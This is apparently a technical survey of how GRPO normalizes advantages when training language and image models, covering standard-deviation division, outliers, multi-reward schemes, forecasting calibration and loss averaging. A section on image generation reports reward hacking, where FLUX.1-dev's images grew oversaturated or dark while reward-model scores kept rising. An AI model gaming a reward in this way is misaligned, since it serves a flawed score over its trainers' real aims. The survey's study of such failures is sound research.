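The factor of 6 keeps advantages roughly as large as in GRPO. Using it is the same as assuming that every group has a standard deviation of 1/6. For example, suppose one group of three answers has rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and another has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO gives the best answer in each group an advantage of +1.22, while the fixed multiplier gives it +3 in the first and +0.3 in the second.

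Four models trained this way improved by 4.7 to 8.7 points on average over five benchmarks. Those gains reflect the new reward as well as the advantage rule. Weng and colleagues also trained with and without the division, and the comparison supported leaving it out.

### A recommender with fractional rewards

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a study of recommender systems, shows that large inflation is not always harmful. It trains models to answer requests on Reddit for films, books or music. Each request has replies from several people, and the model writes a ranked list of titles. The trainer compares eight lists position by position.

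One possible reward for a title is the fraction of repliers who named it, so a title named by one of 40 repliers earns 0.025. If one list in a group of eight has that title at some position and the other seven score zero there, GRPO gives it the same advantage it would give a title that all 40 people named. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can therefore amplify one person's vote by a factor of up to the number of repliers.

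One training run with this reward failed. Llama-3.2-3B's KL divergence from its reference copy, a measure of drift, rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. That run did not control the length of the lists. Qwen3.5-2B trained normally with the same reward, the same division and a length control. Because the two runs also used different models, they do not establish that the length control prevented the failure.

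The table gives Qwen3.5-2B's test recall, the percentage of people's suggestions that appeared in the model's 20 titles. All six runs sampled requests uniformly.

| Reward for a title | Divided by group σ | Divided by a batch-level σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if one randomly chosen replier named it | 21.13 | 20.93 |
| Fraction of repliers who named it | 22.53 | 21.95 |
| 1 if any replier named it | 22.53 | 21.84 |

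Dividing by each group's standard deviation gave the better result in every row, including the one with fractional rewards, so the study treats the amplification as a worst case rather than a typical outcome.

Scale invariance may also explain why the last two rewards tie under group σ. If every successful title at a position has the same number of votes, the fractional rewards are the binary ones multiplied by a constant, so GRPO computes identical advantages. This should be common, since 88% of the titles in the film data had only one supporter. A single supporter's vote is also a real recommendation, so inflating it does less harm than inflating a judge's error.

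### Reward hacking in image generation

Trainers also use GRPO for image generators, where a reward model scores several images made from one prompt. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained the open model FLUX.1-dev this way, with eight images per prompt, and saw clear reward hacking. With the reward model HPSv2, scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and quality collapsed around step 160. With UnifiedReward, another reward model, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style.

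One proposed explanation for the reward hacking is an "illusory advantage". The reward models give similar images almost the same score, and dividing by the group's small standard deviation turns these slight differences into large advantages. HPSv2's scores varied less within a group than UnifiedReward's, and hacking began earlier with HPSv2, as this explanation predicts. The two reward models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

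In the supporting derivation, the gradient's size is proportional to $1/\sigma$, but this holds only if the centred rewards stay fixed. In a near-tied group, the centred rewards are about as small as $\sigma$, so dividing by $\sigma$ keeps the gradient about the same size when it ought to shrink.

The proposed remedy, Pref-GRPO, uses each image's win rate as its reward instead of a score. A judge model compares every pair of images in the group, and an image's win rate is the fraction of the other images it beats. The trainer then applies GRPO's usual formula to the win rates, including the division by σ.

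Win rates do not restore the lost scale. If the judge ranks eight images consistently and without ties, the win rates are always $0,\tfrac17,\dots,1$. Their standard deviation is 0.327, so the advantages run in equal steps from −1.53 to +1.53. Eight nearly identical images therefore get the same set of advantages as eight that differ greatly. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any uniform increase in spread, although Wang and colleagues count the wider spread of win rates as a benefit.

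To help separate the possible causes, they ran a control experiment that kept UnifiedReward's scores but converted them into win rates before training. UniGenBench and GenEval, in the table below, measure how well images match their prompts.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
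| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |
| Pairwise judge, 10% of verdicts flipped | 67.92 | 70.12 |

Most of Pref-GRPO's lead over UnifiedReward comes from a better judge. Converting the scores into win rates accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points on UniGenBench and 0.85 of the 3.25 points on GenEval.

The conversion substantially reduced the drift toward dark images, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence for their account. But the result fits poorly with the role they give to σ, because near-tied groups produce full-sized advantages both before and after the conversion. Weaker updates from near ties therefore cannot explain the improvement. It more likely occurs because win rates limit the influence of an image that scores far above the others. Such an image can get an advantage of up to 2.65 from scores, but only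 1.53 from an untied ranking. Training on UnifiedReward's scores without dividing by σ would test the original explanation directly.

Pairwise judging is reasonably robust to random mistakes, as the last row shows, and the extra time it takes is tolerable for small groups. With eight images per prompt, computing rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3. With sixteen, it took 22 seconds instead of 5, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size.

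### One outlier hides the other differences

Dividing by σ can also shrink differences that matter. Suppose seven answers score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and an eighth gets −10 because of a penalty or a fault in the judge. The outlier raises σ to 3.51. The other seven all get advantages between +0.29 and +0.46, so GRPO reinforces even the worst of them. If the eighth answer had scored 0.6, the advantages of the best and worst of the seven would have differed by 3.21 instead of 0.17.

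Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. As one reward grows without limit, its advantage approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$ and every other advantage approaches $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$. An extremely low reward gives the same limits with the signs reversed. In both cases, the differences among the remaining answers' advantages vanish. Binary rewards also avoid this problem, because when one answer's reward differs from all the rest, the others already have equal rewards.

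Replacing the mean with a robust centre such as the median does not help by itself. Li and colleagues show that when a trainer keeps the raw deviations, a divisor that grows with the outlier still erases the other differences, while one that does not lets the outlier's advantage grow without limit and dominate the update. Omitting the division also lets the outlier dominate. In the example, it would get −9.28, while the other seven would stay at most 0.6 apart.

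Their method therefore limits each deviation before normalizing:

$$\chi_\kappa(u)=\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}},\qquad A_i=\frac{\chi_\kappa(r_i-m)}{\sqrt{s_{\min}^2+\frac1G\sum_j\chi_\kappa(r_j-m)^2}}$$

Here $m$ is a robust estimate of the group's centre. The function $\chi_\kappa$ leaves small deviations nearly unchanged and never exceeds $\kappa$ in size. If $m$ is the median, $\kappa=1$ and $s_{\min}=0$, the best and worst of the seven ordinary answers are 1.44 apart, over eight times as far as under GRPO, and the outlier still gets −2.50.

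A rare excellent answer is also an outlier, so a small κ reduces its reward as it would a faulty reward. For rewards with known limits, a κ well above the largest possible deviation avoids most of this distortion but gives less protection against faulty rewards. The method outperformed GSPO on mathematics, summarization and tool-use tasks, but it also changes how the trainer computes an answer's probability ratio, so the reward rule may not account for all of the gains.

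### Several rewards added together

*GDPO*, from NVIDIA, criticizes adding up several rewards before applying GRPO, because different combinations of rewards can then produce the same advantages. Its example has two answers and two binary rewards, so each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (dividing by $G-1$ in the standard deviation). Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although the better answer now satisfies both requirements instead of one. The second pair of totals is twice the first, so this is another example of scale invariance.

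GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, works in three stages:

1. For each reward separately, it subtracts the group mean and divides by the group standard deviation.
2. It adds the results, with weights if the trainer wants some rewards to count more.
3. It normalizes the sums over the whole batch, so that advantages do not grow with the number of rewards.

In the example, totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71 before the third stage, but totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and +1.41. The third stage divides every advantage in a batch by the same number, so the second pair's advantages stay twice as large as the first's. Without this stage, some training runs failed to converge.

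*GDPO* also says that its method can learn from groups in which every answer has the same total reward. With equal weights, this isn't true of its example, in which three answers get rewards of (1, 1, 0) for one requirement and (0, 0, 1) for the other. The second reward is 1 minus the first, so the normalized rewards cancel and every advantage is zero. With three or more rewards, they don't always cancel.

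More distinct advantages are not always better. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that adding rewards before normalizing them discards information about how an answer traded one reward against another. A fixed weighted sum is meant to discard that information, because a trainer who values two rewards equally has no reason to prefer one answer over another with the same total. GDPO in effect divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation in the group, so the trade-off between rewards changes from one group to the next.

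### Separate normalization can inflate each part

GDPO does avoid one kind of inflation. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that when two rewards tend to move in opposite directions, their sum may hardly vary even though each reward varies a lot. GRPO then divides by a very small σ. Suppose four of eight answers are correct but too long, and the other four are wrong but short. Each answer's total reward is 1, except that one correct answer earns an extra 0.01 for brevity. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65. GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, which is about 0.5, so the two terms nearly cancel and the answer's advantage is about +0.015 before the batch stage.

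But GDPO creates the same problem when a single reward hardly varies. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and a judge scores the readability of seven answers at 0.70 and the eighth, a wrong answer, at 0.71. The table shows the advantages without GDPO's batch stage.

| Answer | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, readability 0.70 | +1.00 | +0.62 |
| Wrong, readability 0.70 | −1.00 | −1.38 |
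| Wrong, readability 0.71 | −0.98 | +1.65 |

A 0.01 difference in readability outweighs being wrong, and GDPO reinforces the wrong answer more than twice as strongly as the correct ones. The batch stage does not correct this, because it rescales all of these advantages together. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* relies on ε to stabilize a reward that is nearly constant within a group, but the usual ε is far too small to dampen a gap of 0.01. A reward that is exactly constant contributes zero even without ε.

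Most of the rewards in GDPO's own experiments are binary, so they cannot produce such a near tie. The risk is greater in work such as *Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), which uses GDPO to train a model to turn recorded notes into readable music programs. Both of its rewards are graded. One measures how closely the program reproduces the notes, and the other is the fraction of 12 yes-or-no readability checks that the program passes. If seven programs pass nine checks and one passes ten, the one that passes ten gets the full +2.65. A program that does not run gets a fixed penalty in both rewards, so a single failure can also be an outlier in each.

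### GDPO's results

The first experiment trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with four answers per question and 100 training steps. Each answer received a reward from −3 to 3 for the correctness of the call and a reward of 0 or 1 for its format. The table gives averages over five runs, in percent.

| Rule | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: correct format | 3B: accuracy | 3B: correct format |
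|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9 | 4.7 | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| Mean-centring only | 29.3 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 | 40.9 | 82.2 |

Mean-centring failed completely on format, which is a good argument for dividing by σ. Format was worth at most 1 point, while correctness covered a range of 6. When the answers in a group differ only in format, GRPO scales that difference up to match those in other groups, while mean-centring leaves it small by comparison. The model probably needed this scaling to learn the format at all. The small difference here was real and easy to verify. Giving format a larger weight might also have worked.

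In mathematics, *GDPO* trained three models with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The next table shows results on the AIME.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
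| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Across five test sets and three models, training with GDPO led to fewer overlong answers than training with GRPO in all 15 comparisons. GDPO was more accurate in 10, tied in one and less accurate in four, so its accuracy advantage is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests.

The formula would predict GDPO's better control of length. When one answer in sixteen is too long and half are correct, the length reward has a standard deviation of 0.242 and the correctness reward has one of 0.5. By normalizing the two rewards separately, GDPO therefore gives length about twice as much weight relative to correctness as a plain sum does, and it continues to discourage overlong answers as they become rare.

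Changing the reward raised accuracy about as much as changing the normalization. When *GDPO* gave the length reward only to correct answers, the 7B model's AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. More answers also went over the length limit, 29.2% with GRPO and 12.3% with GDPO. By contrast, lowering the weight of the original length reward from 1 to 0.5 had little effect on length.

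GDPO's advantage over GRPO was less consistent in the programming experiments. With rewards for passing tests and for length, the test pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher with GDPO than with GRPO. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and exceeded the length limit less often.

### Choosing a remedy

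The remedies protect against different problems. The table shows their effect on three of the groups above, each with eight answers. The floor raises σ to 0.05 whenever it is smaller. Win rates come from the scores themselves, and the bounded rule uses the median, $\kappa=1$ and $s_{\min}=0$.

| Rule | Best answer, 0.71 against 0.70 | Best answer, 1 against 0 | Gap between 0.9 and 0.3 beside an outlier | The outlier, −10 |
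|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | +2.65 | 0.17 | −2.64 |
| No division | +0.009 | +0.875 | 0.60 | −9.28 |
| Floor on σ | +0.18 | +2.65 | 0.17 | −2.64 |
| Win rates | +2.65 | +2.65 | 2.62 | −1.53 |
| Bounded deviations | +2.83 | +2.83 | 1.44 | −2.50 |

Omitting the division and setting a floor both shrink the updates from near ties, but neither solves the outlier problem. Win rates and bounded deviations solve the outlier problem but leave the updates from near ties large. The bounded rule can handle both if $s_{\min}$ is large enough to act as a floor. With $s_{\min} = 0.05$, it gives the best answer in the near tie +0.20 and keeps a gap of 1.43 in the group with the outlier.

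Within a step, batch-level normalization has the same relative effects as no division, but unlike a fixed multiplier, it adapts to the units of the reward. Fayyazi and colleagues use it for a different reason, which is to keep large groups from dominating the gradient when group sizes vary. With several rewards, a trainer could divide each one by its standard deviation over the batch. This would put the rewards on a common scale, as GDPO does, but would not enlarge a tiny difference just because one group is nearly tied.

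Putting a floor on the standard deviation is the smallest change to GRPO, but in groups of eight, a floor below 0.331 has no effect on binary rewards. A trainer can set the floor by scoring the same answers several times and measuring how much the scores vary. This detects only random errors, so it would miss a reward model that scores dark images too high every time.

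## When dividing by the standard deviation changes which answer is best

If every answer has a fixed reward, dividing by the standard deviation changes how fast a model learns each question but not which answer it learns to give. If the reward also depends on chance, or on the other answers in the group, the division can change which answer the model learns to give.

For one question with right-or-wrong rewards, the difficulty weight only multiplies the exact policy gradient by a positive number, which *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves. The weight therefore changes the speed of the model's movement but not its direction.

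The best answer also stays the best with graded rewards if each answer always earns the same reward. If the rest of the group is unchanged, raising one answer's reward raises its normalized advantage, so the answer with the highest reward also has the highest average advantage. This argument fails when the same answer can earn different rewards.

### How a good forecast loses to an overconfident one

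Bereket and Leskovec studied models that forecast uncertain events. The model outputs a probability $\hat p$ that an event will happen, and chance then decides the outcome. The reward is the log-likelihood of that outcome, which is $\log\hat p$ if the event happens and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it doesn't. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning predicting the true probability gives the highest average reward.

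The trainer scores all the forecasts in a group against the same outcome, then normalizes the rewards. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and a group contains four forecasts of 70% and four of 90%.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for forecasting 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Reward for forecasting 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| Mean-centred advantage of 90% | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
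| GRPO advantage of 90% | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

The overconfident 90% forecast usually scores slightly higher than the true probability, but occasionally scores much lower. Mean-centring preserves the size of these differences, so on average it favours the true probability. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which rescales both differences to size 1 and so enlarges the small gain far more than the large loss. The 90% forecast then has the higher average because it scores higher more often.

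For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula. Let $q$ be the true probability. Let $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ be the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ the same quantities if it doesn't. The average GRPO advantage of a forecast $\hat p$ is then roughly

$$\frac{q\,(\log\hat p-\mu_1)}{\sigma_1+\varepsilon}+\frac{(1-q)\,\big(\log(1-\hat p)-\mu_0\big)}{\sigma_0+\varepsilon}$$

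Without the two denominators, this is the exact advantage. With them, the relative weight of the two outcomes depends on how much the model's forecasts vary. If the forecasts are spread evenly over the whole range, $\sigma_1$ equals $\sigma_0$ and the division does no harm. If they cluster above 50%, $\sigma_0$ is larger than $\sigma_1$, which scales down the penalty for overconfidence.

The size of the distortion is easy to work out when the forecasts lie close together around a value $m$. A small change in the forecast changes $\log\hat p$ in proportion to $1/m$ and $\log(1-\hat p)$ in proportion to $1/(1-m)$, so $\sigma_0/\sigma_1\approx m/(1-m)$. Ignoring ε, GRPO then rewards forecasts as if the true odds of the event were

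$$\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{m}{1-m}$$

If the true probability is 70% and the model already forecasts 70%, the update pulls the forecast toward 84%. Once the forecast reaches 84%, the update pulls it toward 93%. For any event more likely than not, the update always pulls toward a higher probability than the current forecast, so the forecast keeps rising until it reaches the highest value allowed. For an event less likely than not, the forecast falls to the lowest value allowed.

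Switching to a different proper scoring rule does not help. Under any proper rule, the true probability must maximize the average score, and this requirement fixes the ratio between the slopes of the two rewards at every forecast. Every smooth proper scoring rule therefore gives the same ratio $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ for closely grouped forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern numerically with the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, and conjectured that it holds for other proper scoring rules.

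### Synthetic events and gene experiments

The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had a true rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the answers to its questions were drawn at random according to that rate. The "model" was a table of parameters that produced a forecast from 1% to 99% for each category.

Training with GRPO led to forecasts of 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category below it, as the calculation above predicts. The other rules led to forecasts close to the true rates.

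In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real laboratory work. Researchers had used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn down individual genes in human cells and measure the effects. Each question gave the name of a gene and 15 marker genes for a cell trait, and the model estimated the probability that turning down that gene would strongly affect the trait. The effect was strong in half the examples. Training used four forecasts per question and 16 passes through the data, and the test covered genes the model had not trained on.

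The table below reports three measures. Calibration error is the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency, averaged over ten bins of forecasts. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen negative one. Accuracy is the share of forecasts that fall on the right side of 50%.

| Rule | Calibration error: synthetic | Calibration error: genes | AUROC: synthetic | AUROC: genes | Accuracy: synthetic | Accuracy: genes |
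|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without σ | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 67% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 68% |

The problem barely affects accuracy, because a forecast pushed from 70% to 99% stays on the same side of 50% and counts as correct just as often. AUROC does fall, because GRPO gives a 60% event and a 95% event nearly the same forecast, which loses the ranking between them.

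The synthetic calibration error is about what you would expect from extreme forecasts. True rates above 50% average about 75%, 24 percentage points below a forecast of 99%.

The figure for genes comes from GRPO's checkpoint at epoch 15, and an earlier checkpoint might have been better calibrated. Bereket and Leskovec tested all four models at that epoch, where validation reward peaked for the other three, but GRPO's had started to fall much earlier. Someone monitoring that reward could have stopped training sooner, but would still have been optimizing the wrong target.

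### Forecasting real events

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues had already seen signs of overconfidence in forecasts of real events. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, using the Brier score and groups of four. With GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division by σ.

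These shares do not measure calibration, since some events really are nearly certain. But the GRPO model often forecast exactly 0 or 1, even on a question where it had described the event in its reasoning as merely improbable. To explain this, Turtel and colleagues argued that normalization shrinks the rare large losses a model needs to learn calibration, and Bereket and Leskovec later gave a similar explanation. When the division was removed, however, some answers mixed languages or broke into gibberish.

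Taking chance out of the reward also avoids the distortion. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, scored forecasts against Polymarket prices instead of outcomes. Each forecast then has a fixed reward, so dividing by σ cannot change which one is best. Levy kept the division, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from −1.66 to −0.42 on a score where higher is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, scored −0.62.

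When Levy trained on actual outcomes, also with the division, the models settled on 50% for every question instead of becoming overconfident. Levy attributes this to noisy outcomes. The formula for closely grouped forecasts doesn't predict this result. The models also had to find their own information in old versions of Wikipedia articles, so the experiment differs from the price-based one in more than the reward. In a note added a year later, Levy regrets keeping the division in the outcome-based runs and says it weakens their results.

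### Forecasts with several possible outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. Let $q_k$ be the true probability of outcome $k$, and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of the model's rewards when outcome $k$ occurs. In large groups, GRPO rewards forecasts as if the true probabilities were

$$\tilde q_k=\frac{q_k/(\sigma_k+\varepsilon)}{\sum_j q_j/(\sigma_j+\varepsilon)}$$

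This target matches the true probabilities only if all the $\sigma_k$ are equal. If the more likely outcomes have smaller $\sigma_k$, the target is overconfident. Otherwise it may be underconfident, or it may move probability from one outcome to another.

Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the standard deviation of the model's rewards is half as large under the second outcome as under the other two. The target becomes 38%, 46% and 15%, so the second outcome has the highest target probability even though the first is most likely.

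The target can also be too cautious when there are only two outcomes. If an event has a true probability of 70% and the model's forecasts cluster around 40%, the formula for clustered forecasts gives a target of 61%. This caution is temporary, because once the forecasts rise past 50%, the target exceeds 70% and moves toward 100%.

The proposition applies to a fixed model, and the target changes as the model changes. It also assumes that all the forecasts in a group start from the same evidence. This isn't true of the agents that Ye and colleagues trained, which search a news archive and may find different articles. Finding out what happens in a full training run therefore requires an experiment.

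They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events with groups of 16. They tried each of two proper scoring rules with and without dividing by the standard deviation. They tested on 230 later events, each forecast on several dates. The Brier scores below sum over all outcomes and range from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Training reward | Brier score with σ | Brier score without σ | Unusable forecasts with σ, of 3,188 | Unusable forecasts without σ |
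|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so both runs with the division ended up worse than no training. In the first row, leaving out unusable forecasts, each of which counts as 2, reduces the gap from 0.090 to about 0.04. In the second row, the gap stays at about 0.09 without them, so the second row is clearer evidence of worse probabilities.

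Accuracy did not differ significantly in either comparison. The models trained with rewards divided by the standard deviation gave overconfident forecasts, although the proposition allows other distortions.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Some trainers add a diversity reward, such as a bonus for each answer in the group that differs from the one being scored. Each answer then affects the rewards of the others, so even a leave-one-out baseline depends on the answer it applies to, and subtracting it can change the average update.

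Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what happens instead. Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the average reward that answer $y$ earns for itself, and $\text{ext}(y)$ the average total that the other answers earn when $y$ is in the group. Up to a constant factor, the expected update pushes each answer according to

$$\text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y)$$

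The exact gradient of the group's average reward has $\alpha=1$. A baseline that doesn't depend on the group gives $\alpha=0$. Mean-centring and RLOO both give $\alpha=-1/(G-1)$, so an answer benefits from lowering the others' rewards, which is what "tournament" in the title refers to.

In a group of two, both answers earn the diversity bonus if they differ, and neither does if they are the same. Subtracting the mean removes the bonus either way, so the model learns nothing about diversity however large the bonus is. Larger groups keep a fraction $\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$ of the bonus's proper weight, which is one third for groups of four, three sevenths for groups of eight, and always less than half.

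All of this happens before any division by σ. Dividing adds a second distortion, which Gao and colleagues measured on a question with four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each answer also earned a reward equal to the fraction of other answers in its group that gave a different option. The table shows the probability of the best option once training converges.

| Rule | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 6 | G = 8 |
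|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.537 | 0.537 | 0.537 | 0.537 |
| Mean-centring | 1 | 0.875 | 0.813 | 0.792 |
| Mean-centring and σ | 1 | 0.686 | 0.814 | 0.713 |

Mean-centring puts too much probability on the best option at every group size. Dividing by σ removes more than half of this error for groups of four, about a third for groups of eight, and none for groups of two or six. When Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with the division, the probability of the best option ended at 0.695 for groups of four and 0.717 for groups of eight, close to the calculated values.

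The groups of four show why dividing by the standard deviation, σ, matters. Near the resting point, the model samples only the best option, A, and the second best, B.

| A answers / B answers | Reward for A | Reward for B | Mean-centred advantage of B | GRPO advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 1 | 1.33 | 1.50 | +0.125 | +1.73 |
| 2 / 2 | 1.67 | 1.17 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 1 / 3 | 2.00 | 0.83 | −0.29 | −0.58 |

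A lone B answer scores only 0.17 higher than the three A answers, because its diversity bonus slightly outweighs its lower quality. Mean-centring gives B a small advantage for this lead, while GRPO gives it the largest advantage in the table, which raises the probability of B. Small differences can therefore matter too much here, as they do with a noisy judge, but in this example the result is closer to what the trainer wanted. The model's average reward at rest is 1.27 with the division and 1.16 without it, compared with a maximum of 1.32.

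This benefit did not carry over to a more realistic task. Gao and colleagues trained the same model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its answers would match the spread of opinion there. The reward for an answer was twice its share among real respondents, minus the fraction of other answers in its group that were the same. The table shows the squared distance between the model's distribution of answers and the real one on 510 new questions. This distance was 0.197 before training.

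| Rule | G = 2 | G = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-centring and σ | 0.508 | 0.207 |
| Mean-centring | 0.491 | 0.181 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 |

With groups of two, both of the usual rules made the model give the majority answer almost every time, which left it much further from real opinion than before training. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference for groups of two and slightly worsened the result for groups of four. Most of the error comes from mean-centring, so removing that division would not fix it.

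### Crediting an answer with what it adds

Team-GRPO, the remedy that Gao and colleagues propose, compares the group's total reward $R$ with what it would be if answer $i$ were missing:

$$A_i=R(\text{group})-\frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\text{group without }i)$$

The second term does not depend on answer $i$, so the average update follows the exact gradient. Groups of two need a different baseline, because the diversity of a single answer is undefined.

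A larger bonus sometimes also works. For a symmetric bonus like the one above, multiplying it by $\frac{2(G-1)}{G-2}$ restores its proper weight under mean-centring, though no factor works for groups of two. For groups of four the factor is 3, and a model trained with it gave the best option a probability of 0.538, almost exactly the optimum.

No factor works in general either when a reward multiplies an answer's quality by its distance from the others, as in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025). That study found that removing the division by σ improved both quality and diversity, and attributed the improvement to noise in its reward model. Both versions would still have had the distortion from mean-centring.

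### Terms added after the division

So far, the whole reward has been divided by σ, but many training methods add a bonus or penalty to the loss after this division. The model converges where that term balances the reward, so dividing only the reward by σ changes where it converges.

Dividing by the standard deviation σ can change which answer is best even with fixed right-or-wrong rewards. GRPO divides the reward by σ but not the KL penalty, which weakens the penalty relative to the reward as if it had been multiplied by σ. In large groups, the penalty has half its nominal strength at a success rate of 50% and about a fifth at 5%. The model can therefore settle further from its reference copy than it would without the division.

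In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) analyse a case in which the balance between the reward and a term that favours variety decides whether training fails. Without an answer key, a trainer can reward answers that agree with the group's majority. On its own, this reward makes the model give its most common answer every time, right or wrong, so trainers add the variety term. As the model concentrates on one answer, the rewards vary less and σ falls. Dividing only the reward by σ then strengthens it relative to the variety term when that term is most needed.

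If the trainer divides both terms by the same σ, the resting points do not change. Hwang and Hwang prove this for a simplified model of training on a single question.

A bonus for rare answers shows how much the order matters. Suppose the majority reward is 1, and each answer also earns $c$ times the negative logarithm of its share of the group. When one answer disagrees with all the others, it scores higher than they do if

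$$c>\frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

which is about 0.37 for groups of 16. This is also the threshold that Hwang and Hwang find for preventing collapse when the trainer adds the bonus before the division. If the trainer adds it afterwards, $c$ has to be about two to three times as large.

In tests with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the MATH-500 problems, the measured thresholds were near the predicted ones in both cases. Adding the bonus before the division prevented collapse and raised pass@32, because more correct answers remained among the samples. It also lowered single-attempt accuracy, since the model no longer put nearly all its probability on the majority answer.

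## Response length and how the loss is averaged

GRPO also divides each answer's loss by its length, which gives every answer the same total weight. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth as much penalty per token as a wrong answer of 100 tokens, and a short correct answer gets more reinforcement per token than a long one. This should make the model's correct answers shorter and its wrong answers longer.

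The prediction matters because answers often get longer during training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers did, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to check and revise its work. If the averaging rule causes some of the growth, users are paying for tokens that don't improve accuracy.

### What the length division rewards

The score of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' scores, so dividing that sum by the answer's length $L$ has the same effect as dividing its advantage by $L$. With mean-centred advantages and a success rate of 50%, a correct answer's advantage of +0.5 becomes +0.005 if the answer has 100 tokens and +0.0005 if it has 1,000. For a wrong answer, the values are −0.005 and −0.0005, so a long wrong answer is penalized less than a short one even though both earn the same reward.

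Let $m_+$ be the average of $1/L$ over a question's correct answers and $m_-$ the average over its wrong ones. In large groups, and leaving out σ, the average update for the question is

$$\big[(1-p)\,m_++p\,m_-\big]\,\nabla_\theta p+p(1-p)\,\big(\nabla_\theta m_+-\nabla_\theta m_-\big)$$

The first term raises the success rate, with a weight that falls as answers get longer. A question with answers of 8,000 tokens gets an eighth of the weight of one with answers of 1,000. Hard questions tend to need long answers, so this counteracts the division by σ. With groups of eight, dividing by σ gives a question with a 10% success rate more weight than one at 50%, but this extra weight is canceled if the harder question's answers are 25% longer.

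The second term shortens correct answers and lengthens wrong ones with equal strength, $p(1-p)$. If a change in the model's behavior affects the lengths of correct and wrong answers equally, the two effects cancel. The averaging rule can therefore increase overall length only if the model treats the two cases differently, for instance by writing more when it is struggling to find a solution.

### Dr. GRPO's diagnosis and its experiments

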